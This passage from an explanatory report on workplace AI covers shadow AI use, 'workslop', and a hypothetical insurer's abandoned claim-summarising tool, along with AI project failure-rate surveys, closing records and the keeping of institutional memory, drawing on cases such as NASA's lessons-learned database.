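|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 48,000 people worldwide | Using AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Using AI tools for work that the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 people in the UK and US | Using free versions of AI tools the company has approved | 34% |
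| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Using AI without oversight from the IT department | Up to a third |

These figures measure different things. Someone who pastes a customer's medical history into an approved tool, for example, may break policy without using an unapproved one. The surveys all show that the practice is widespread, but not how much of it is a workaround, which depends on why people do it. The closest evidence is in the Cybernews survey, where 52% of employees said their employer provided approved tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

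In the same survey, 57% of those using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew and supported it. A team may therefore know that the official tool is poor while the people who bought it do not.

Employers can have good reasons to ban AI tools, as Samsung did in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. But a ban can also lead staff to use AI where their employer can't see it. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants described using AI on their personal laptops despite a ban. They had a particular reason to take the risk, since working without AI could leave them slower than their colleagues. One, who sometimes has colleagues reporting to them, had "turned a blind eye" to others' use. Concealment is common among other workers too. In the Melbourne study,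 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI, and people interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) described removing the signs of AI use as a skill their work required.

### Repairing a colleague's AI output

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking. The main survey on it, from September 2025, covered 1,150 full-time US desk workers. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, ran it with Stanford's Social Media Lab. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month, and that each case took about two hours to sort out. The recipients judged whether the work was AI-generated and whether it was poor.

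The share of people who admit to sending workslop depends heavily on how one counts. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports 53%, based on a survey and counting everyone who said at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. When the survey first came out, Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) gave a figure of 18% of AI users. Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive, and the 2026 article's remedies, such as building trust and a sense of control, are close to what the company sells.

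A later round brought the total to nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and the UK. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it, according to BetterUp.

ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI 'workslop'* describes a survey by the software company Zapier of more than 1,100 people who use AI at large US companies. Respondents said they spent about 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, but 92% said AI made them more productive. Both can be true, since revising a draft can be quicker than writing one. But an employer who asks only whether AI helps won't learn how much time employees spend fixing its output.

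Zety, which sells résumé templates, surveyed 1,000 people in the US who had already encountered workslop, so its results can't show how common workslop is. According to HR Dive, 39% said workslop was unacceptable and got corrected, 31% said people tolerated it, and 21% said people overlooked it if deadlines were met. In the BetterUp survey, 34% of recipients told teammates or supervisors about it, The Decoder reports. That is far more than the 7% among Tucker and Edmondson's nurses, but people may overstate how often they speak up, and complaining to a teammate about a colleague's report does not tell anyone that the tool behind it has a fault.

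### How the signal disappears

Suppose reading a claim file takes 30 minutes and reading its summary takes six. If the insurer's handlers rely on the summaries, the tool saves 24 minutes a claim, or 400 hours a month on 1,000 claims. If they also reread half of the files, the average claim takes 6 + 0.5 × 30 = 21 minutes and the saving falls to 150 hours. If they reread 80% of the files, the tool saves no time, and if they reread all of them, it adds 100 hours of reading a month.

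The usage counts stay at 1,000 a month throughout, and claimants have no new reason to complain. The monthly check doesn't reveal the lost time either, because it compares summaries with files and doesn't cover what the handlers do.

A workaround can even make the record look better than it should. When a nurse scans a patient's barcode on a doorjamb, the system logs a correct match, although nobody has checked who is in the bed. Usage figures for an AI tool can be similarly misleading if employees must use it. Niederhoffer and colleagues argue that blanket mandates encourage people to use AI for show. A handler under such a mandate might open every summary and ignore it.

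Unapproved tools distort the figures in the other direction. If handlers switch to an unapproved model, use of the approved one falls, and its owner may conclude that the department needs few summaries.

### Seeing workarounds without driving them out of sight

Koppel and colleagues used five methods and found that each alone would have revealed only some of the workarounds. They list which methods revealed each of the 15 types, so readers can count how many types each method revealed.

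| Method | Types found, out of 15 | What the insurer could do | How it could become surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 13 | Sit with a handler for a morning | The observer passes names to a manager |
| Failure analysis | 13 | Have handlers and IT staff list how each step could fail | Managers note who admits to what |
| Staff meetings | 10 | Discuss recent rereading as a team | Colleagues learn who skips steps |
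| Interviews | 6 | Ask for ten minutes about the last file someone reread | Answers end up in appraisals |
| Override records | 3 | Count how often handlers open a file after its summary, and ask why | Software ranks handlers by name |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the failure analysis took place at one hospital and the override records covered a month at four others. But the records did badly because they contain an entry only when a nurse overrides the system, and scanning a barcode on a doorjamb requires no override. They were also vague. Of the 31,772 medicine overrides that the researchers could classify, 24,620 involved a scan that failed for no stated reason.

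Records are still the easiest way to find out where to look. If the insurer's document system showed handlers opening 70% of files after reading the summary, up from 20% before the update, somebody could ask them why. Where staff correct the AI's text, records of their edits help in the same way, since a fact that people keep adding by hand is probably one the tool keeps leaving out. Neither kind of record will show when a handler notices a gap and fills it from memory.

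Observation gives the fullest picture, but people tend to follow the rules more closely when someone is watching. Koppel's nurses knew about the observers, so the study may have missed some workarounds. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes a Dutch study that avoided this problem by using disguised observation at four hospitals. An employer could probably do this to its own staff only once. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents monitoring software that detects unapproved AI agents on company computers, but software installed there can't detect agents on a personal laptop.

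If handlers learn that opening a file counts against them, some will stop opening files, and the omissions will start to reach claimants. The insurer could lower that risk by counting rereads for the whole team, keeping names out of the interview notes and having someone other than the handlers' manager do the interviews. Staff who speak up also need protection from blame.

They also need to see results. A nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, a workaround can become official practice or prompt a redesign when a company has a way to act on what it hears. The insurer could have added the handler's private sentence about earlier claims to everyone's instructions the same week.

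## Abandoned deployments

*Abandonment* is an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system. The insurer made that decision after nine months and wrote nothing down. A manager who wonders two years later why the department has no summariser will find an old invoice and perhaps a colleague who vaguely remembers the tool. Research on why organisations abandon AI mostly covers public scandals and projects that never reached their users, whereas the insurer's tool reached its users and caused no public scandal.

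### What counts as abandonment

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, use this definition and keep it separate from *non-development*, a decision not to build a proposed system. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, include decisions not to build, but count only cases where the reason is harm that the system does or might do. The insurer gave up because the tool saved no time, so its case falls outside their definition.

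Several other events look like abandonment from outside. An owner may suspend a system in one place and keep it running in another, as Uber did when it stopped its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. An owner may also drop a single feature, as HireVue did when it removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants. If the insurer had switched to a newer model that summarised files better, that would have been a replacement, because a machine would still be doing the job.

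Surveys can blur this last distinction. In a survey by the software company Asana, reported by CIO Dive, more than a third of IT leaders who had invested in AI the year before were either pulling back or replacing their tools with "better alternatives". That figure would include both a firm that had switched to a summariser it liked better and a firm that had given up on summarisers.

Abandoned systems also come back. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Many practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey expected their organisation to resume its abandoned project if it had "more time" or "better employee bandwidth".

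Abandoning a deployment can be a good decision if the system doesn't work, does harm or can't be funded properly. But an organisation can also lose a sound system that ran into practical trouble. By the end, the insurer's tool was slowing the department down, so dropping it was better than keeping it as it was. Fixing it might have been better still, but nobody at the insurer looked into that.

### Why organisations stop

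Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 academic papers, news articles and industry reports, and sorted the reasons they found into six categories. Then they looked for real cases in two places.

One source was the AIAAIC repository. The researchers searched its records of the responsible organisations' responses for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". Of 2,109 entries, 143 matched. They discarded 52 because no AI system was involved or because the owner had only updated the system or had brought it back, which left 91. The other source was an online survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. Its 28 usable responses produced 17 cases. In 12 of these the organisation had abandoned the system, and in five it had continued although the respondent thought it should have stopped.

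| Category | Examples | Public cases, out of 91 | Survey cases, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, over-reliance | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Public backlash, resistance from users | 45–48 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability | 37–38 | 1 |
| Development problems | Too little data, poor performance, no agreed measure of success | 23–26 | 14 |
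| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no senior sponsor | 3–10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | Cost, lack of expertise, slow development | 4 | 9 |

A case can fall into several categories, and the ranges mark places where Chappidi and Singh give two different counts.

Ethical concerns figured in 89% of the public cases and 18% of the surveyed ones, while resource constraints figured in 4% of the public cases and 53% of the surveyed ones. Much of this contrast must come from how cases enter each collection. AIAAIC depends on publicity, and outsiders can see discrimination far more easily than a lack of resources. Even an owner's public explanation may be incomplete. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for spreading misinformation, its spokesperson cited the cost of running the model as a factor in a statement that didn't mention misinformation.

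Chappidi and Singh's survey draws on information from inside organisations, but it is so small that a single case moves any of its percentages by about six points. They also recruited through professional networks. It is safer to conclude that ordinary reasons such as poor data and shifting priorities are common, and that a public repository will hardly ever show them, than that half of all abandoned projects run out of resources.

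The two collections also cover different stages of a system's life. About 85% of the public cases ended after deployment. Only one of the 12 abandoned projects in the survey had been deployed, a chatbot for people applying to public assistance programmes. The respondent who described it gave several reasons, including low take-up in the pilot, changed priorities, worries about misinformation and the lack of a defined measure of success. A tool like the insurer's, which staff used every day and which ended quietly, is therefore nearly absent from both collections.

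That last reason came up in four of the 12 abandoned projects. Without an agreed measure, it is hard to say when a project has failed, and most respondents described no set process for deciding whether to continue. Some teams apparently found out late about problems present from the start. Two lacked reliable correct answers to train or test the system against, but stopped only after they had begun working on the model.

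The same gap can keep a bad system in use. One of the five projects that continued against the respondent's judgement was a language-model tool for summarising press coverage of Congress and policy. Another extracted details from leases. The respondent had warned about invented facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". With a rule for when to stop, the insurer might have stopped sooner or noticed in the third month that the tool needed a repair.

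### When the public forces the decision

Public pressure can end a deployment, as an internal process can. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in areas such as policing, welfare and hiring. In 24 of them, the owner had abandoned the system by the time the researchers wrote their paper. They counted a product that many cities bought as abandoned if even one city dropped it.

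The campaigns tended to go through six phases, not always in order. First, someone outside discovers that the system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh, for instance, had experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it. Critics then diagnose the problem by testing the system's outputs or requesting documents. They spread their findings through the press, protests or social media, and enter a dialogue with the owner, which may begin with a denial. The owner, or a court or legislature, then decides whether to repair, keep or drop the system. In the final phase, which Johnson and colleagues call "death", the owner winds the system down and the people it affected may seek redress.

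Publicity could end a deployment quickly. Oregon decided to stop its child maltreatment prediction pilot, which had run for four years, two weeks after an Associated Press story. Courts were much slower. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home care an algorithm had cut worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement. Organisations also abandoned consumer products faster than systems they used on people who didn't know about them, and a stand-alone chatbot was easier to drop than a system that other procedures relied on.

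Nobody is likely to run such a campaign against a summariser that claimants don't know about, but the owners in the public cases had some habits that probably don't depend on publicity. Relatively few explained why they had abandoned a system, even when journalists asked. Most did not review the decisions the system had already influenced. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that employers had rescreened rejected CVs or that child welfare agencies had reopened closed cases. The UK's exam boards were an exception and withdrew every grade an algorithm had assigned, replacing it with one based on teachers' assessments.

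A product can also continue under another name or owner after a customer drops it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing product, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's technology in 2023 and still maintains versions of it. A police force that looked up only the current product name could miss what Los Angeles had learned.

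Johnson and colleagues worked from public documents. They suspect that shareholders or finances also influenced some decisions. They put their annotated cases online, so another city can look up what happened.

### What the headline failure rates measure

Few individual explanations are on record, so people who want to know how often AI projects fail usually turn to surveys. The best-known figures measure quite different things, and none of them came from a statistics office.

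The most famous figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, in which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) write that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" from generative AI. In the first half of 2025, as part of Project NANDA at MIT, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. Fortune (2025) gave different numbers for the same work, 150 interviews and 350 employees.

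The only visible basis for the 95% is a set of figures on tools built for a specific task. Some 60% of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. Success meant that users or executives credited the tool with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. If the three figures share a base, which Challapally and colleagues don't state, the 95% breaks down like this:

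- 40% of organisations never looked at a task-specific tool;
- 40% looked at one but ran no pilot;
- 15% ran a pilot that did not lead to success.

On that reading, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots, the report gives figures of 50% piloting and 40% implementing, so four in five of those that ran a pilot went on to implementation. The report also counts a modest gain as a failure, as Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school points out in a post quoted in Raynovich's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. Werbach could find no further support for the 95% figure and called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

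Challapally and colleagues list limitations, including that the figures are based on interviews and that definitions of success varied. They also attribute most failures to tools that don't learn, and they have a stake in that conclusion because Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn (Virtualization Review, 2025).

The 95% includes organisations with promising pilots still under way and may leave out some that have just dropped a tool, so it doesn't measure abandonment. Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after the pilot. At that point, a manager at the insurer who looked only at usage counts might have called the summariser a success.

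Counting unfinished projects as failures can greatly inflate a failure rate. www1.ru (2026) reports that, in a consultancy's survey of 50 large Russian organisations, they had postponed or closed about 90% of the generative AI pilots they launched in 2025. That figure includes pilots that are still running or have changed form. The organisations cut short 30–40% of the pilots.

Other figures count companies instead of projects. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior staff in North America and Europe and found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. The 42% would include a company that tried three ideas and kept one, even if that one was excellent, but not a company that put every project into use and then closed them all. The average company scrapped 46% of its projects between proof of concept and broad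 adoption, which is more informative but also leaves out tools that fail later.

The 42% figure, which S&P published in May 2025, is also older than that date suggests. What appears to be the same report, 451 Research's *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025), is dated 13 January, and S&P Global says the adoption findings describe the position in late 2024. The models those companies gave up on are now several generations old.

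The newest figure also counts firms rather than projects. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported on 18 November that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. A firm that drops one of its 50 AI tools counts the same as a firm that drops everything. As companies try more projects, this kind of figure will tend to rise even if each project is more likely to succeed than before. Five months earlier, ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) covered a CambrianEdge.ai report in which only 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives after quality failures and trouble with adoption. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different reasons for stopping, but neither measures how many projects ended.

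*Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, by the research and advisory firm Gartner, reports that at least 50% of generative AI projects are abandoned after proof of concept. It refers to an analysis of "hundreds of GenAI implementations" but doesn't describe the sample, list the questions or define a project. The wording is almost identical to an earlier Gartner forecast, carried by APMdigest, that at least 30% of such projects would be abandoned at that stage by the end of 2025. Both give the same four reasons: poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs and unclear business value. Gartner may have measured the outcome and confirmed its explanation, but readers have no way to check.

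A less well-known survey is the most useful here because it separates tools abandoned during development from tools abandoned after people had used them. S&P Global (2026) asked staff at energy and utility companies about AI initiatives from the past 12 months. Staff classified 34% of the initiatives as terminated, including 9% of all initiatives that their companies had decommissioned after deployment. Another 37% were running and delivering value, so companies closed roughly one deployed initiative for every four that succeeded, all within about a year. The termination rate across all industries was 26%. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 42%, which is a share of companies rather than initiatives.

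| Figure | Share of what | Would the insurer's tool count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, Challapally and colleagues | Organisations without a task-specific tool that has a marked effect | Perhaps not, if a manager still praised it at six months |
| 42%, S&P Global, 2025 | Companies that dropped most AI initiatives before production | No, because it reached production |
| Over half, Hale | Firms that have dropped AI projects over unclear goals | Only if the insurer gave that reason |
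| 18%, *AI Rollback* | Organisations that pulled back after quality or adoption problems | Yes, if the person answering knew about it |
| At least 50%, Gartner | Generative AI projects that ended after proof of concept | Unclear |
| 26%, S&P Global, 2026 | AI initiatives | Yes, if the person answering knew about it |

A high closure rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI is disappointing people. Few of the energy companies thought their AI initiatives had fallen short of their objectives. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, whereas more than 80% in the CambrianEdge.ai report saw no meaningful improvement. The gap may be partly because respondents were asked about individuals in one survey and businesses in the other, and METR's experiments give good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. A sensible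 company would also close weak projects early if trying things had become cheap. None of the surveys distinguishes such a company from one that wasted its money.

### A closing record

To decide whether to buy a summariser, a second insurer would need to know what the first one tried, what went wrong and whether the fault is likely to recur. Even a perfectly accurate failure rate does not provide this information, which the first insurer's next claims manager also needs. It would fit on a page or two, and the people who ran the tool could write most of it in a single review meeting.

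| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Abandonment after nine months in use, with no replacement. The head of claims decided. |
| System | Claim-file summariser built on a general-purpose model. Names of the provider and product, and the model version before and after the update. Instructions unchanged since launch. |
| Purpose and target | To let handlers decide claims without reading the whole file, with material omissions in at most 5% of summaries. |
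| Amount of use | About 1,000 summaries a month. |
| Results | Material omissions in 4 of 100 checked summaries before the update and 48 of 800 after it. Nobody measured how often handlers miss facts without the tool. |
| What staff did | Started rereading files after the update and in the end reread all of them, adding about 100 hours of reading a month. One handler had a private instruction that made the tool list earlier claims. |
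| Reason for stopping | The tool saved no time. |
| Suspected cause | The model update. The department cannot confirm this, because it kept no fixed set of test files and did not record which files were long. |
| Fixes not tried | Giving everyone the private instruction, going back to the earlier model version, using the tool only for short files. |
| Decisions to recheck | Claims that handlers decided from a summary alone after the update. |
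| Conditions for trying again | Four tests, a named owner and a date for the next look. |

The record gives counts because percentages would hide how little evidence there is. Four omissions in 100 summaries are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. A reader who sees only "4% to 6%" may blame the provider with more confidence than the department had.

The reason for stopping and the suspected cause need separate entries. The department stopped using the tool because it was losing time, which happened because handlers no longer trusted the summaries. A record that said only "no time saved" would lead the next manager to look for a faster tool, when the department needed a more complete one. The list of untried fixes lets a later reader judge whether closing the tool was right. The list of decisions to recheck matters to claimants, since a household underpaid because of an omission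 is still short of the money after the tool is withdrawn.

Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations set out the conditions for returning to an abandoned system and keep them up to date. "When the technology improves" is a poor condition, because somebody will always be able to say that it has. "More time" is not much better. A good condition is one that a person who wasn't there can test, and the insurer could use these:

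- The provider gives notice of model updates and lets the department stay on the old version while it tests the new one.
- The tool makes a material omission in no more than six of 200 old files, half of them long.
- The department has measured how often handlers miss material facts without AI, and the tool does better.
- In a four-month trial, handlers take at least ten minutes less from opening a claim to deciding it.

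The record should also name someone to repeat the test on the old files every six months, because a result for one version of a model soon goes out of date. Preparing the test means reading 200 files once and listing the material facts in each. At 30 minutes a file, this takes 100 hours, about as much time as was wasted on rereading in a single month. Checking a new model's summaries against the lists would then take a day or two.

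## How organisations keep and lose what they have learned

A closing record helps the insurer only if a later manager finds it and acts differently because of it. *Institutional memory* is what an organisation has learned and can still find and use after the people involved have moved on. Research on the subject usually starts from a 1991 article by Walsh and Ungson. They defined organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history that people can use in present decisions. More than 300 articles had cited theirs by the time *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* examined what later researchers took from it.

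Both definitions require more than storage. If nobody knows about a file on a shared drive, the information in it is stored but can't affect any decision.

### Where the memory sits

Walsh and Ungson described five places where an organisation can hold memory: people, culture, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, the structure of roles, and the physical layout of the workplace. Layout matters little to a claims department with electronic files. Written records should be listed separately, because managers tend to think of them first.

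| Place | What it could hold at the insurer | How the insurer could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| People | A handler remembers that the summaries skipped earlier claims | The handler changes jobs |
| Routines | The monthly check of 100 summaries | The check stops when the tool does |
| Roles | Someone whose job includes hearing complaints about the tool | A reorganisation leaves the job unfilled |
| Records | The closing record | Nobody remembers where it is |
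| Culture | A shared habit of checking summaries against the file | New staff arrive and never pick it up |

A routine preserves what to do but not why. If the insurer bought another summariser and revived the monthly check, a new manager could run it for years without knowing that the check can't distinguish a bad update from a run of long files. A colleague who was there could explain this, but only if they still work at the insurer and somebody thinks to ask.

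### Accidents that happen twice

Trevor Kletz, once a safety adviser to the petrochemicals division of the British company ICI, made the remark that inspired IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database*, a collection of major incidents kept by the Institution of Chemical Engineers: "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." In *Lessons from Disaster*, Kletz (1993) gathered cases of similar accidents recurring in the same company, typically a decade or so apart, after the staff who had dealt with the last one had moved to other jobs. Kletz thought the knowledge to prevent industrial accidents usually existed but people failed to use it. According to *Learning lessons from chemical incidents*, his book opens by rejecting the idea that such accidents occur because nobody knows how to prevent them.

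The London Underground averaged 20 escalator fires a year between 1958 and 1987. Staff called them "smoulderings". Some caused damage and passengers breathed in smoke, but nobody died, and staff got used to calling the fire brigade only if a fire seemed likely to get out of control. The Underground did not carry out recommendations made after earlier fires. In November 1987 a fire that started beneath an escalator at King's Cross station killed 31 people.

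Writing a lesson down, finding it later and acting on it are separate tasks. The Underground had written recommendations but did not act on them, while the insurer never wrote its lessons down.

Kletz's cases show that a written report is not enough to prevent a repeat accident, even when the consequences are far worse than an underpaid claim. They can't show how often companies forget, because a company that remembers its lesson has no second accident to include.

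### How fast knowledge fades

Economists and management researchers describe the loss with a simple model:

K(t+1) = λK(t) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of usable knowledge at the start of month t, q(t) is what the organisation learns during that month, and λ is the share of the old stock that it keeps from one month to the next. If the organisation learns nothing new, the share left after n months is λⁿ. After a year, about 69% remains if λ is 0.97 and about 28% if λ is 0.90. Half the stock is gone after 23 months in the first case and in less than seven in the second.

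If the organisation learns the same amount q every month, the stock grows until each month's losses equal that month's learning. Setting K(t+1) equal to K(t) gives a ceiling of q/(1 − λ), which is about 33 months' worth of learning when λ is 0.97 and ten months' worth when λ is 0.90. Raising λ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the ceiling, as would learning twice as fast. A department that holds plenty of reviews but forgets most of them should probably work on keeping what it has.

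Suppose the insurer's claims department learned one unit a month about its summariser for nine months, then dropped the tool and learned nothing more. Two years later, it would still have 43% of what it had learned if λ, the share of knowledge kept from one month to the next, were 0.97, and about 5% if λ were 0.90.

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, looked for this kind of loss in 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all franchises of one corporation, with ten owners between them. Using a year and a half of weekly data, they found that the unit cost of production fell significantly as stores gained experience, but that the knowledge behind the savings depreciated rapidly. This knowledge spread between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners.

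The study measured knowledge through costs, so it can't show what the staff forgot. Fast-food workers tend to change jobs often, so a claims department with long-serving handlers may well keep more of what it learns. A small team will also lose knowledge less smoothly than the model implies. If only two handlers know the instruction that makes the tool list earlier claims, the department loses that knowledge all at once when the second one leaves.

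The model also uses the same λ for knowledge that people have lost and knowledge that has gone out of date. Better record-keeping can slow only the first kind of loss.

### Forgetting on purpose

Some forgetting is useful. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of things past?*, used case studies of international business alliances to develop a typology of organisational forgetting, based on whether the forgetting is accidental or deliberate and whether the knowledge is new or established. *Managing Organizational Forgetting* (Martin de Holan, Phillips and Lawrence, 2004), a version for managers, argues that companies must manage how they forget as well as how they learn.

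| | New knowledge | Established knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | *Failure to capture*: a handler's private instruction never reaches anyone else | *Memory decay*: handlers who have relied on summaries get worse at reading a long file |
| On purpose | *Avoiding bad habits*: the department stops new staff from learning to approve summaries unread | *Unlearning*: a much better tool arrives and handlers give up rereading every file |

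Most of the knowledge the insurer lost had never been captured, and a review meeting could have prevented that. Preventing memory decay takes practice, such as having each handler work a few files a month without the tool. Unlearning requires evidence, because handlers would be right to keep rereading until somebody showed them that the new summaries were complete.

### NASA's lessons-learned database

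Since the mid-1990s, NASA has run the Lessons Learned Information System, a searchable database of lessons from its missions. Two audits a decade apart examined whether managers used it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers in 2001. GAO's *NASA* (2002) reports that 115 of 192 replied. Under NASA's guidelines, managers were supposed to consult its database of lessons before major milestones, but 27% had not heard of it before the survey. In the previous two years, 23% had submitted a lesson and 43% had not. Some 58% said that NASA's processes and systems did not let them retrieve the right lesson at the right time.

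NASA's database then held more than 900 lessons on many topics, and one official needed about two weeks to go through them. Nobody checked whether old entries still applied, and they stayed in the system indefinitely. NASA counted visits and searches but did not record whether anyone had applied a lesson to a project.

Managers also had little time to contribute, and some feared that describing a mistake would make them look like bad project managers. One told GAO that "people are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up".

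The audit describes a lesson that NASA had learned but did not apply. NASA had learned from the failure of its 1992 Mars Observer mission that a spacecraft should transmit data on its own condition during critical events. But the Mars Polar Lander, which cost $113 million to develop, was not designed to do this during its descent. When NASA lost the lander in December 1999, investigators could identify only a probable cause, which was that false signals from the unfolding legs had made the engines shut down too early. Transmitting the data would not have saved the lander, but it would have given the investigators much better evidence.

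After the audit, NASA improved the database's search and accepted lessons in more formats. Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) described much the same problems. The auditors surveyed the managers of 28 science and space flight projects launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database, 12 had contributed to it, and only six called it useful. One had found nothing useful but added that "we were able to say that we had checked this box". Managers said that the database was outdated and hard to use, and that its lessons came from projects unlike their own.

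NASA had also weakened its rules. Until 2007, managers had to supply lessons throughout a project, but the newer policy asked for them only at the end. By then the original manager may have left, and one manager explained that NASA breaks up a mission's team soon after launch. Only ten of the 28 managers knew they had to contribute lessons.

More money did not clearly lead to more lessons. Over three years, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, although some of its money paid for knowledge sharing across the agency.

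NASA's managers made little use of the database, but in the 2001 survey they named engineering reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues as their main sources of lessons. These sources work well within a project or a centre, but they depend on knowing whom to ask, and they are lost when that person retires. The 2012 sample is small, but the two surveys agree on so much that their general findings are hard to doubt. NASA still maintains the database and now has a chief knowledge officer. A claims department has much less at stake than a space agency, so its staff would probably be no more willing to search a database.

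### Do lessons expire with the model?

Some of the NASA managers had not contributed because they thought their spacecraft were too unusual for their lessons to help anyone else. A similar objection is stronger for AI, because providers replace models within months, and by the time anyone reads a lesson about a model, nobody will be using it. On this view, the insurer was right not to spend an afternoon writing a closing record.

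Models change quickly, and a deployer doesn't always choose when. But the objection also depends on a failed deployment teaching people mostly about the model, and the insurer's closing record contains several kinds of lesson.

| Lesson | What it is about | After the next update |
|---|---|---|
| The updated model left a material fact out of 48 of 800 checked summaries | Model version | Expires as a description of the tool |
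| The model lists earlier claims only if told to | Model version | May expire; one test will tell |
| A summary that omits earlier claims or medical reports can mislead a handler | Task and data | Survives |
| The monthly check has to record which files are long | Task and data | Survives while files vary in length |
| Handlers reread files without telling the tool's owner | Organisation | Survives until the department gives them a reason to speak up |
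| Nobody measured how often handlers miss facts without AI | Organisation | Survives until somebody does |

How long a lesson lasts can depend on how it is written. "Add this sentence to the prompt" may be useless advice for the next model, but "the summary must list earlier claims" will be true as long as earlier claims affect what the insurer pays. The Mars Observer lesson likewise lasted because it concerned what investigators need after a failure, which did not depend on the spacecraft's design.

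Suppose a closing record contains four lessons about the model version, three about the task and data, and three about the organisation, with a monthly λ of 0.80, 0.97 and 0.99 respectively. After a year, the equivalent of 0.3 lessons about the version, 2.1 about the task and data, and 2.7 about the organisation would still be useful, which is about half the record. If all ten lessons had concerned the version, less than a tenth would be left. These numbers are invented, and a team that spent its time adjusting prompts would have more lessons that expire quickly. But the objection holds only if nearly all the lessons expire quickly, which seems unlikely for a tool that failed partly because nobody asked the handlers what they were doing.

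A lesson about an old model can often become a test for the new one, so the objection is also wrong to assume that the lesson is worthless. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system at Meta that investigates faults in the company's computing infrastructure. The paper examines a group of incidents with the same symptom, in which servers suddenly rejected requests and programs kept crashing. The affected service and the recent changes differed from one incident to the next, so the previous cause was a poor guide, but the same comparisons and checks remained useful. Likewise, the files whose summaries lacked a doctor's report belong in the test set that the insurer's closing record calls for.

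There is some direct evidence that stored knowledge can survive a change of model. Ghosh and colleagues ran their system, including its library of diagnostic procedures, with Anthropic's Claude and then with OpenAI's Codex. It scored 30% with Claude and 31% with Codex on finding the exact cause. Claude without the system scored 11 percentage points lower than Claude with it. That gain can't all be attributed to the library, because the system includes more than stored knowledge, and the library's procedures concern Meta's infrastructure rather than the faults of language models. The result still suggests that some useful knowledge doesn't have to be relearned when the model changes. The system's score for how well the evidence supported its claims differed more between models, at 65% with Claude and 74% with Codex.

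The objection is right that old lessons can do damage. Because nobody removed expired entries from NASA's database, readers stopped believing that a search was worth the trouble. At the insurer, a lesson such as "we tried a summariser and it didn't work" could stop the department from testing a far better model two years later. The model version and retest date in the closing record help prevent this, as long as somebody deletes any lesson that a retest contradicts. The risk from old lessons therefore justifies removing outdated entries regularly, but not abandoning the records.

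### Searching old failures with language models

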